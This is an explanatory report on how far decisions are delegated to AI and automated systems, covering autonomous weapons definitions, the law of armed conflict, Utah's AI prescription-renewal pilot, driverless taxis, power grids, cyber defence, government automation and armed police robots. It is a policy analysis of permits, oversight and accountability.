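# AI decision authority outside defence, and the licensing of AI systems to use lethal force

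## What it means to let an AI system decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) now plays a part in decisions that can kill, injure or ruin people, in hospitals, transport, public offices and policing as well as in war. How much of each decision people leave to the software varies widely.

Three programs could be watching the same stretch of road in a war. The first marks a truck on a screen as a probable missile launcher and recommends a strike, and an officer decides whether to order it. The second marks the truck, counts down ten seconds and fires unless the officer presses a button. The third runs on a small drone that flies beyond radio range, searches the road and dives on whatever looks like a launcher, with nobody watching. All three could use the same camera and recognition software, but if the officer fell asleep, only the second and third would attack.

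### From advice to unsupervised operation

Decision authority is the power to settle a matter so that action follows. A program that only gives advice has no such authority, because a person may reject the advice. The most important decisions are critical decisions, where an error can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty or loss of an essential service.

Advice can turn into delegation gradually. Under prior approval (often called "human in the loop"), the system proposes an action and a person must agree before it goes ahead. Under supervised operation ("human on the loop"), the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In unsupervised operation, the system acts and nobody can stop it in time. Decisions about insulin doses can be delegated in the same steps as decisions about weapons.

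| Arrangement | The insulin dose | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software suggests a dose; a nurse decides on one and injects it | No dose |
| Prior approval | A pump has the dose ready and asks the nurse to confirm | No dose |
| Supervised operation | The pump sets the dose itself; the nurse watches the readings and can halt it | The dose goes in |
| Unsupervised operation | The pump sets the dose overnight while the patient sleeps and nobody watches | The dose goes in |

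The big jump comes in the middle of the table. Under prior approval silence means no, and under supervised operation it means yes.

An AI system can gain more authority in practice without anyone changing the rules. A nurse who confirms forty doses an hour without reading them gives approval in name only, and people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it (automation bias). Supervision can also be nominal. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on AI in war, lists sentry guns, the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence among the "out of the loop" systems. A person may be able to switch them off, but cannot watch and react nearly as fast as the machine.

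The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are used inconsistently. *Warfare*'s example of a human *on* the loop is a self-aiming rifle that shoots only at a target a human has picked. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a weapon whose human operator picks the target as having a human *in* the loop. An official who promises to keep a human in the loop therefore promises rather little without specifying what the human does and how long the human has to do it.

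### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The definition is used well beyond the Pentagon, and it expressly includes weapons that an operator can override.

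The directive contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. The weapon can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, all by itself.

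That line is harder to apply than it looks. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander selected that formation, but it no longer exists, and the directive does not specify whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one.

The definitions also overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that *is intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, yet in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it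 act alone. If so, a permission has to specify the mode of use as well as the hardware.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. No revised text seems to be public yet.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which need not contain any AI. It then strikes when its sensor readings of heat, shape, movement or radar signals match a general "target profile", such as the signature of a type of military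 vehicle.

By that test, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, and the ICRC says so, but Directive 3000.09 excludes mines. The two definitions serve different purposes. The directive's definition determines which weapons need approval from senior officials before they are developed and fielded. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest, and it uses mines as its precedent. States first tried fences, monitoring and time limits, found them insufficient, and in 1997 most of them banned anti-personnel mines.

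The ICRC is concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon neither knows nor chooses the specific target, time or place of a strike, because the surroundings trigger the weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identifies this as the core problem.

The ICRC also disputes the idea that such a weapon "decides" anything. It holds that a human always makes the decision to launch and to attack, and remains accountable for it. This is surely right about responsibility, since a commander cannot pass the blame to a weapon. But once the commander has decided to attack, software still determines which truck is hit and when, and that is the authority the commander hands over.

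### Piloted drones and targeting software

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon under either definition, even though nobody is on board. It may hold its own course and height, but, as the ICRC explains, human operators select the targets and fire the weapons. The word "drone" refers only to the pilot's location, so it also covers aircraft that select their own targets. The ICRC accepts that these can qualify as autonomous weapons.

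The same type of drone can attack a target chosen by its operator or by its own software, and the two attacks look much alike from the outside. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, while software could keep a drone on course after it lost its radio link. Russia's V2U can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. Just Security describes both cases and a less clear one from Libya. A 2021 UN report led some analysts to conclude that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters there autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

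Targeting software is the disputed case. Such a program might combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, then give an officer a ranked list of targets. The ICRC leaves these "decision support systems" outside its definition, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems. The Pentagon's position, as an official told Bloomberg, is that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV).

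CSIS thinks the line is in the wrong place because the directive's test is about what a system does, and software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones can "select and engage" just as a missile can. The paper would classify any agent that selects and engages targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system, whether the agent is in a munition or in the software that commands one.

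That seems correct, and it follows from the directive's logic. But the paper also says the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is a far larger class, and it would include the program with the ranked list, where an officer still chooses. Whether that program holds decision authority depends on the officer. If the officer has the time and information to reject an entry, and sometimes does, the program is giving advice. But if the officer approves every entry within seconds, then whatever the manual calls it, the program has in effect made the selection.

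NDTV reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the table above, that is a move from prior approval to supervised operation.

### Two legal standards for killing

In armed conflict the governing rules are those of international humanitarian law, and three of them do most of the work.

- **Distinction** allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives: a truck taking soldiers to the front is a lawful target during that trip, and the same model of truck full of fleeing civilians is not.
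- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive against the concrete and direct military advantage, so a strike on a radar may be lawful on an empty hill and unlawful beside a crowded apartment block.
- **Precautions** oblige the attacker to do everything feasible to check the target, spare civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, which can mean choosing a weapon that an operator can still stop over one that is too fast for anyone to stop.

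Distinction also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one raising a rifle to shoot when seen through a sensor.

All three rules call for judgement about particular circumstances. A person firing an ordinary weapon can make that judgement about a known target at a known moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make it before activation. The ICRC concludes that the user must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That may be manageable for a type of enemy submarine, which stays a military objective, but it is nearly impossible for a requisitioned truck or a person, whose legal status can change within seconds. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and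 to restrict the others to targets that are military by nature.

States disagree about how much of this the law already requires, and treaty talks have not settled the matter. The United States takes a looser view. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the primer explains does not mean a human in the loop. A person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

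The ICRC and the Pentagon both accept that, for some weapons, human judgement can come before the launch. They disagree about how tightly one must limit the targets, area and time for that advance judgement to be meaningful.

Police work under a much stricter rule, set out in the UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms. Officers may use firearms against people only for a short list of reasons, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means are not enough. They may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, and they must normally identify themselves and give a warning first. Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* reports that many of the key norms in the Basic Principles and in a 1979 UN code of conduct are widely regarded as binding international law.

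A soldier may generally shoot an enemy soldier who poses no threat at that moment, because the enemy is a combatant, but a police officer may not shoot someone merely for being a known murderer. A target profile can describe a tank, but it is hard to see how one could describe a situation in which only lethal force would prevent a death.

### What a limited licence would be

A limited licence falls between a ban and unrestricted authority. It lets a named system make a named kind of decision within stated bounds, under supervision and for a fixed time, and the issuer can withdraw it. The term is this report's shorthand, not an established legal instrument. No state appears to issue a single document of this kind for lethal force, but several existing instruments serve some of the same functions.

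The legal review determines whether a new weapon can be used lawfully at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to the protocol to carry out this review. In the ICRC's view, a weapon needs a new review if the way it selects or engages targets changes, including through machine learning.

In the United States, certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, known as a senior review. This is closer to a licence, because it covers particular algorithms, missions, environments and targets, and effectively lapses when those change substantially. Rules of engagement are the orders that define when forces may use force in a given operation.

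Contracts can also set limits, but a supplier's limits last only as long as the customer accepts them. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Today article *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions.

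The fixed term is the rarest element. In an October 2026 memorandum on weapons against drones, the Pentagon tells officials to use "interim, conditional, or time-bound approvals" when tests support a low or manageable risk. According to the announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a safety review also need not be repeated for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. On paper, such an approval is very close to a limited licence, although the systems covered need not be autonomous and their targets are drones.

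The memorandum, however, is meant to speed up approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as an attempt to reform the department's historically lengthy approvals process. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for a refusal, but the announcement mentions no such requirement for an approval.

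## Civilian decisions being handed to AI systems

Some civilian permissions come much closer to a limited licence than anything the Pentagon has published. Utah lets a named company run a one-year test, under doctors' review, of software that renews prescriptions. California requires companies to qualify in stages to run driverless taxis, and in 2023 it withdrew one company's permission. In other fields, software already acts alone, and its owners needed no public permit.

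### Diagnosis and prescriptions

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being tested again in 12 months. The FDA reported that in a trial with 900 patients, the software detected 87% of the cases that were more than mild and correctly cleared 90% of the patients without such disease. A specialist still makes the full diagnosis and decides on treatment, but a patient whom the software wrongly clears may not see one for a year.

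Utah is testing whether software can prescribe medication. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for otherwise unlawful conduct as long as the company keeps to its protocol. Utah did not license the software as a doctor. The promise covers only renewals and lasts 12 months, though the office can end it at any time for any reason.

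A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the old label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network of prescription records. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and lab tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If everything fits, it proposes another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug at the same dose. If the information conflicts or the case is complex, it must pass the patient to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

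The agreement lists 192 drugs, mostly for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, but the original list included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills.

Doctors step back in three phases, which the agreement originally defined like this:

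1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Only in phase one must a doctor approve each renewal before it goes out. From phase two on, the reviewing doctor sees a renewal only after it has gone out, so the pharmacist is the last person who can stop a bad one in time. Pharmacists see a label on every AI-generated renewal and may send any of them back to a Doctronic doctor.

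The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This makes sense, since doctors can learn little about blood thinners from 250 uneventful allergy prescriptions. But 250 is still a small number. If doctors found no serious errors in that many prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1 in 80.

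Early news stories about AI prescribing without doctors described a plan that had not yet taken effect. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one in August 2026. In October a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The 12-month term ended that month, and Utah does not seem to have announced whether it extended the deal.

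### What Utah's first results can support

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The software proposed renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They thought 69% of the referrals were right and 31% were overcautious.

Out of 1,000 requests, the software would propose 720 renewals, and a doctor would hold back about 65 of them. In phase two, those 65 would go to the pharmacy before a doctor reviewed them. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the software. For 97% of the proposed renewals, at least one of the two doctors was satisfied. According to State of Utah slides for the medical board, doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with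 each other.

So some of the 65 are ordinary differences of opinion. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they may not have known about symptoms it failed to ask about. The state has started an independent review, which should provide stronger evidence than these numbers.

It is also unclear what counts as passing. Doctronic's protocol uses agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. A newer Utah pilot requires at least 95% agreement. Doctronic would fail that test if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91%) and pass if either doctor's approval were enough (97%). Regulators need to define passing before the results come in.

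Another benchmark is the share of requests that the software approves. Doctors found some referrals overcautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state insists that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients. That may conflict with the fee of $4 per renewal that Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported at the launch.

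The safety record so far is short but fairly good. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents, and Doctronic's own analyses rated the disputed cases as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, but conceded that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

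### Who answers for an AI prescription

Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name. Utah says in its published answers that this doctor is accountable and that the licensing standards for such professionals are unchanged. In the signed agreement, however, the licensing division promises not to discipline a provider who relies on the software and whose only role is to be the named prescriber, even for what would normally be unprofessional conduct. This removes one of the state's usual ways of making doctors care about what is prescribed in their name. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the software.

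Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability when an error injures a patient. In a commentary quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's protocol includes regular updates and feeding clinical outcomes back into training, so the software that later works without doctors may differ from the version they check in phase one.

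In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal, and said the board's role is advisory. The safety argument is sound for phase one, but it does not address the board's worry about phases two and three. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

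State and federal law technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah has expanded the experiment. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, one new pilot, with the company Legion Health, covers only psychiatric drugs that patients already take. On October 5, 2026, the state announced three more pilots. August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. The boldest of these pilots is with Nolla Health, whose app scores a patient's acne from photographs and can start treatment with a drug the patient has never taken.

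Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out Nolla's terms. Two doctors review every prescription at first. To advance, the app must reach 95% agreement with them and must never miss a patient who should not get the drug (a "hard stop"). The first phase covers 100 patients and the second 400, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), and the app may prescribe only eight creams and gels. A doctor chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews, so the board's complaint had some effect. After a severe incident, the company must immediately return to full human review and report the incident within 24 hours.

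Other states are more restrictive. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes state limits on therapy chatbots and a complaint that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed in May 2026, the first action of its kind.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have been given more authority than any AI system in Utah. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in several US cities with nobody at the wheel. The car makes critical decisions alone, such as braking for a child or pulling out into traffic, because no remote operator could react in time. Waymo employs people to help when the software has trouble with a situation, such as which lane to use around roadworks. Software usually advises a person, who then decides, but here the staff only advise and the car can reject their advice.

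In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether these cars may be on the road, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares.

1. The company tests with a trained driver in the car, who can take over.
2. It applies to test without a driver. It must have a communication link to the car and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with it.
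3. It applies to deploy the cars for public use. Its application states where, how fast and in what weather they can drive, and the cars must not drive themselves outside those limits.
4. It gets separate permission from the commission to carry passengers, first in a pilot and then as a paid service.

The company must report collisions to the DMV, and the DMV can restrict or suspend its permits. Under a 2024 law, police can issue the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule.

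Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through all of these stages. Its first DMV deployment permit, in September 2021, let its cars operate in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and in no worse than light rain or fog. On August 10, 2023, the commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

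On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over to the kerb, as it would after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet.

A human driver might well have hit the pedestrian too. The real failure was the second decision, to drive on without knowing where she was, which most people would not do. The company's engineers had written a sensible rule for minor crashes, but the software applied it to a crash that was not minor.

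The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash and 75 days after the expansion, but left in place its permit to test with a driver. The DMV cited danger to the public and misrepresentation. It said Cruise had at first shown officials only the part of the video before the dragging, and that the department had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report in a federal investigation of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a month later.

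The permit worked in that the state could take the cars off the road in a day without going to court first. But the regulator depended on the company for evidence, and the company had a strong incentive to keep the cars running.

Britain is not as far along. It passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the government planned to have the full authorisation scheme running only in the second half of 2027.

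### Power grids and cyber defence

Grid operators delegated some life-and-death decisions to automatic systems long before modern AI. When a fault or a sudden loss of supply threatens a grid, relays disconnect lines and whole neighbourhoods within a fraction of a second. In North America, where the grid runs at 60 hertz, automatic schemes start cutting off customers when the frequency falls to about 59.5 hertz or a little lower. Engineers choose the thresholds in advance under mandatory reliability standards, but nobody approves each disconnection because it has to happen too quickly. In the blackout of April 28, 2025, the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in under half a minute despite automatic disconnections.

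People still make slower decisions, such as whether to cut off customers' electricity to protect the grid. In February 2021, grid operators in Texas ordered utilities to cut off millions of customers in freezing weather because the whole grid was minutes from failing. Machine learning mostly helps such operators with forecasts and warnings. No large grid operator appears to have publicly given a learned model the authority to cut off customers by itself.

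Google's data centres offer a clearer example of the shift from advice to supervised operation. In 2016 an AI system built by its DeepMind laboratory recommended cooling settings for staff to apply. By 2018 the system applied them itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which a separate control system checked against safety limits. Staff could take back control at any time. A mistake there would cost Google money or interrupt a service, which is much less serious than a hospital losing power.

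Cyber defence delegates decisions to AI most widely and with the least public oversight. Security software monitors a company's computers for signs of a break-in. With automatic response switched on, it can cut an infected machine off from the network or disable a user's account before any employee has seen the alert. Microsoft's Defender does both. The reason is again speed, since ransomware can spread through a company while the person on duty is still reading the first warning.

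No regulator licenses these actions one by one. The network's owner gives permission by buying the product and choosing its settings, and can exempt machines that must never go offline. Staff investigate afterwards and restore access. The permission covers only the owner's network. In the United States, breaking into the attacker's computer in return is generally a crime.

Software that acts on a false alarm can hurt people. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a normal part of Windows for a virus and quarantined it, which made computers around the world restart repeatedly. Some hospitals in Rhode Island temporarily turned away emergency patients without traumatic injuries. The software did not use modern AI, but like an AI system with decision authority, it could act on its own mistake on many machines at once.

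### Government decisions about people

Governments mostly let software sort people and leave the final decision to an official, at least on paper. Canada's immigration service lets software find some routine visitor visa applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. The service requires this because a wrong refusal can separate a family.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as a documented case of large-scale harm from automated decisions. The scheme searched for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, so a student who worked all summer and claimed benefits in winter would seem to have earned money while on benefits. The person had to prove otherwise, and if they did not respond, the government could raise a debt from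 the averaged figure. The scheme raised about A$1.8 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It used simple arithmetic rather than sophisticated AI, but that is little reassurance, because the harm came from treating a failure to respond as agreement.

The US Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement and border control, revised its AI policy, Directive 139-08, in September 2026. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reports that the directive still bans relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil enforcement penalties and denials of benefits. But the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the directive, "including prohibited uses". The officer must consult relevant officials and record the technical and operational reasons for the waiver, which cannot override law, regulation or government-wide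 policy.

The ban is therefore weaker than it looks, because a single official in the department that wants to use the system can waive it. Even with a waiver, a human must still make the decision where another law independently requires it.

The revision also changes when a person must oversee the AI. The January 2025 version required oversight for AI that affects safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. The new version requires it for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. An office that describes its software as a minor input might now escape the requirement. The effect will depend on who classifies the software and whether anyone checks the classification.

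Even without a waiver, "solely" is a weak restriction. An officer who looks at a face recognition match for five seconds and signs the form has formally not relied solely on AI. In 2020, for example, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams on the strength of a match. The search had picked out an old licence photo of him, and a security contractor then chose him from a set of photos. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed to bar arrests based solely on a match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. The second rule matters more, because a line-up built around the computer's suspect is hardly independent evidence.

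In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a software score of a defendant's risk of reoffending when sentencing, as long as the score does not determine the sentence. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether a judge has followed that rule. The European Union's top court was stricter in a 2023 case about credit scores. It ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, regardless of who formally issues the decision.

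Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in benefits, policing, migration and essential infrastructure. The maker must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it fails, resist automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the training and authority to do this. For face recognition and similar identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately, although police and border authorities can get an exemption.

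This is far more demanding than the DHS directive, and no agency official can waive it by memo. The duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Systems for the public uses listed above now have until December 2, 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

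### What could carry over to weapons

| Domain and decision | How far authority has passed by late 2026 | Who permits it | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: screening for diabetic eye disease | The software refers or clears the patient alone | FDA | Full diagnosis and treatment |
| Medicine: renewing a prescription | Prior approval in Utah's pilot; later phases are plans | Utah's AI office and licensing division | Every renewal, in phase one |
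| Transport: driving a taxi | The car drives alone within set limits | In California, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission | Advice in confusing situations; emergencies |
| Power grids: cutting off customers | Pre-set relays act alone in emergencies; AI mostly advises | Grid operators, under reliability standards | Planned cuts and restoring power |
| Cyber defence: isolating machines and accounts | Often automatic, with staff able to reverse it | The network's owner | Exemptions, investigation and restoring access |
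| Government: benefits, immigration, arrest and custody | Mostly advice; some automatic approvals | Legislatures and the agencies themselves | Usually refusals, arrests and sentences |

Much of this could apply to a weapon. A permit could specify an area, hours and types of target, much as Cruise's first permit specified streets, hours and a top speed. It could expire unless someone decides to renew it. After a serious error, the weapon could immediately require prior approval again, as in Utah's newer pilots. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes extending expiring, revocable permits to high-risk AI in general. The Cruise case also suggests that a regulator should get the recordings directly, before the operator decides which part to show.

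Utah's second phase, which relies on reviewing decisions afterwards, would not carry over to lethal force. A doctor who spots a bad renewal a few days later can phone the patient, who may not have taken the first pill, but reviewing a strike afterwards can only help prevent the next mistake. Utah's office is less willing to test an AI system when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that rule, decisions to kill people would be among the last to delegate.

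Canada's rule, which automates the less harmful decision and leaves the other to a person, fits weapons rather better. A weapon built this way could withhold fire automatically, for example when it detects a child, but would need a person's approval to attack. The rule works less well for a defensive gun facing incoming missiles, because people can also die if the gun doesn't fire.

The biggest difference is that weapons face an adversary. Patients rarely try to trick a prescription system, so Utah's officials could reasonably answer the outside testers' findings by pointing to typical users. An enemy has a strong reason to look for a pattern that makes a weapon miss or hit a civilian bus. Agreement with doctors in 95% of ordinary cases would be a poor guide to performance against an enemy. Of the five domains, cyber defence is the closest match, because attackers study the defences and can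 try to provoke a false alarm. But the software usually acts only on its owner's machines, and staff can restore an account it has disabled.

Military secrecy would remove another safeguard, outside scrutiny. Utah publishes its agreements and gives patients a way to complain, and California learned about the dragging from another agency. An armed force would keep its weapon's limits secret, since an enemy who knew them could hide just outside them. Witnesses to a mistaken strike may be dead or on the other side of the front. Independent inspectors with security clearance could partly make up for this, but they would have to find for themselves many of the errors that patients and bystanders report in civilian life.

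Some people affected by civilian permits consent to the risk, but others do not. Doctronic's patients agree to take part and can ask for a doctor instead. Passengers choose to get into a driverless taxi, but pedestrians, such as the woman in San Francisco, never agreed to the risk it poses to them. Pedestrians at least live under the government that issues the permit, and can sue the company or vote against the officials. Civilians in a war zone usually can't sue a foreign army or vote against the officials in charge of it, and the army's weapons are meant to kill the soldiers it targets.

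## Armed robots and drones in policing and security

On July 7, 2016, a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiations, officers carried out a plan approved by the police chief, David Brown. They attached about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered it to the other side of the gunman's wall and set off the charge, killing him. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, describe this as the first time police killed a suspect with a robot.

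The robot had no decision authority. Officers decided to kill, drove the machine and triggered the bomb. Brown said any other plan would have put officers in grave danger, while critics answered that the man was cornered and the police could have waited. The policing standard allows intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, so the dispute depends on whether the man could still have hurt anyone if the police had waited. He had told negotiators that he had planted bombs. Police later found none, but Brown could not have known that at the time.

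A 2021 California law requires police to list their military-style equipment and get local approval for its use, which raised the question of armed robots in 2022. Oakland's police discussed arming a robot that autumn but soon dropped the idea. San Francisco's police went further. When Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's board of supervisors, added a line to the draft policy forbidding robots to use force against anyone, the police replaced it with one allowing robots to kill. The local news site Mission Local reported that Peskin accepted the change because lethal force might sometimes be the only option.

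On November 29, 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots carrying explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative was available. A week later, after protests, it reversed its decision and banned police from using robots for deadly force. Both votes concerned robots steered by an officer, and nobody in the city was proposing to let a robot choose whom to kill.

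### Drones that launch themselves

Since then, police have bought a lot more automation, so far without weapons. A "first responder" drone waits in a dock, often on a roof. When an emergency call comes in, it can fly itself to the address, often arriving before any patrol car, while an officer watches the video remotely and can take over. People still decide whether to use force. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) names San Francisco, Berkeley, Santa Ana and Stockton among the cities where police want drones in this role.

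Residents mostly object to the cameras. At a San Francisco hearing in October 2026, opponents asked for a warrant requirement, but the police commission advanced the policy without one. In *EFF to San Francisco Police*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Lipton and Hussain (2026) complain that the department's drone use has outpaced its written policy. A department that buys drones before writing the rules for them could do the same with armed drones.

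Manufacturers might stop police from arming their drones. Many people believed that Skydio, which supplies San Francisco's police and sells whole fleets to other departments, would not let customers arm its drones. Its earlier statements had led people to think it would stop the military from doing so, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had "gotten some things wrong". He called it misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seem bad to them.

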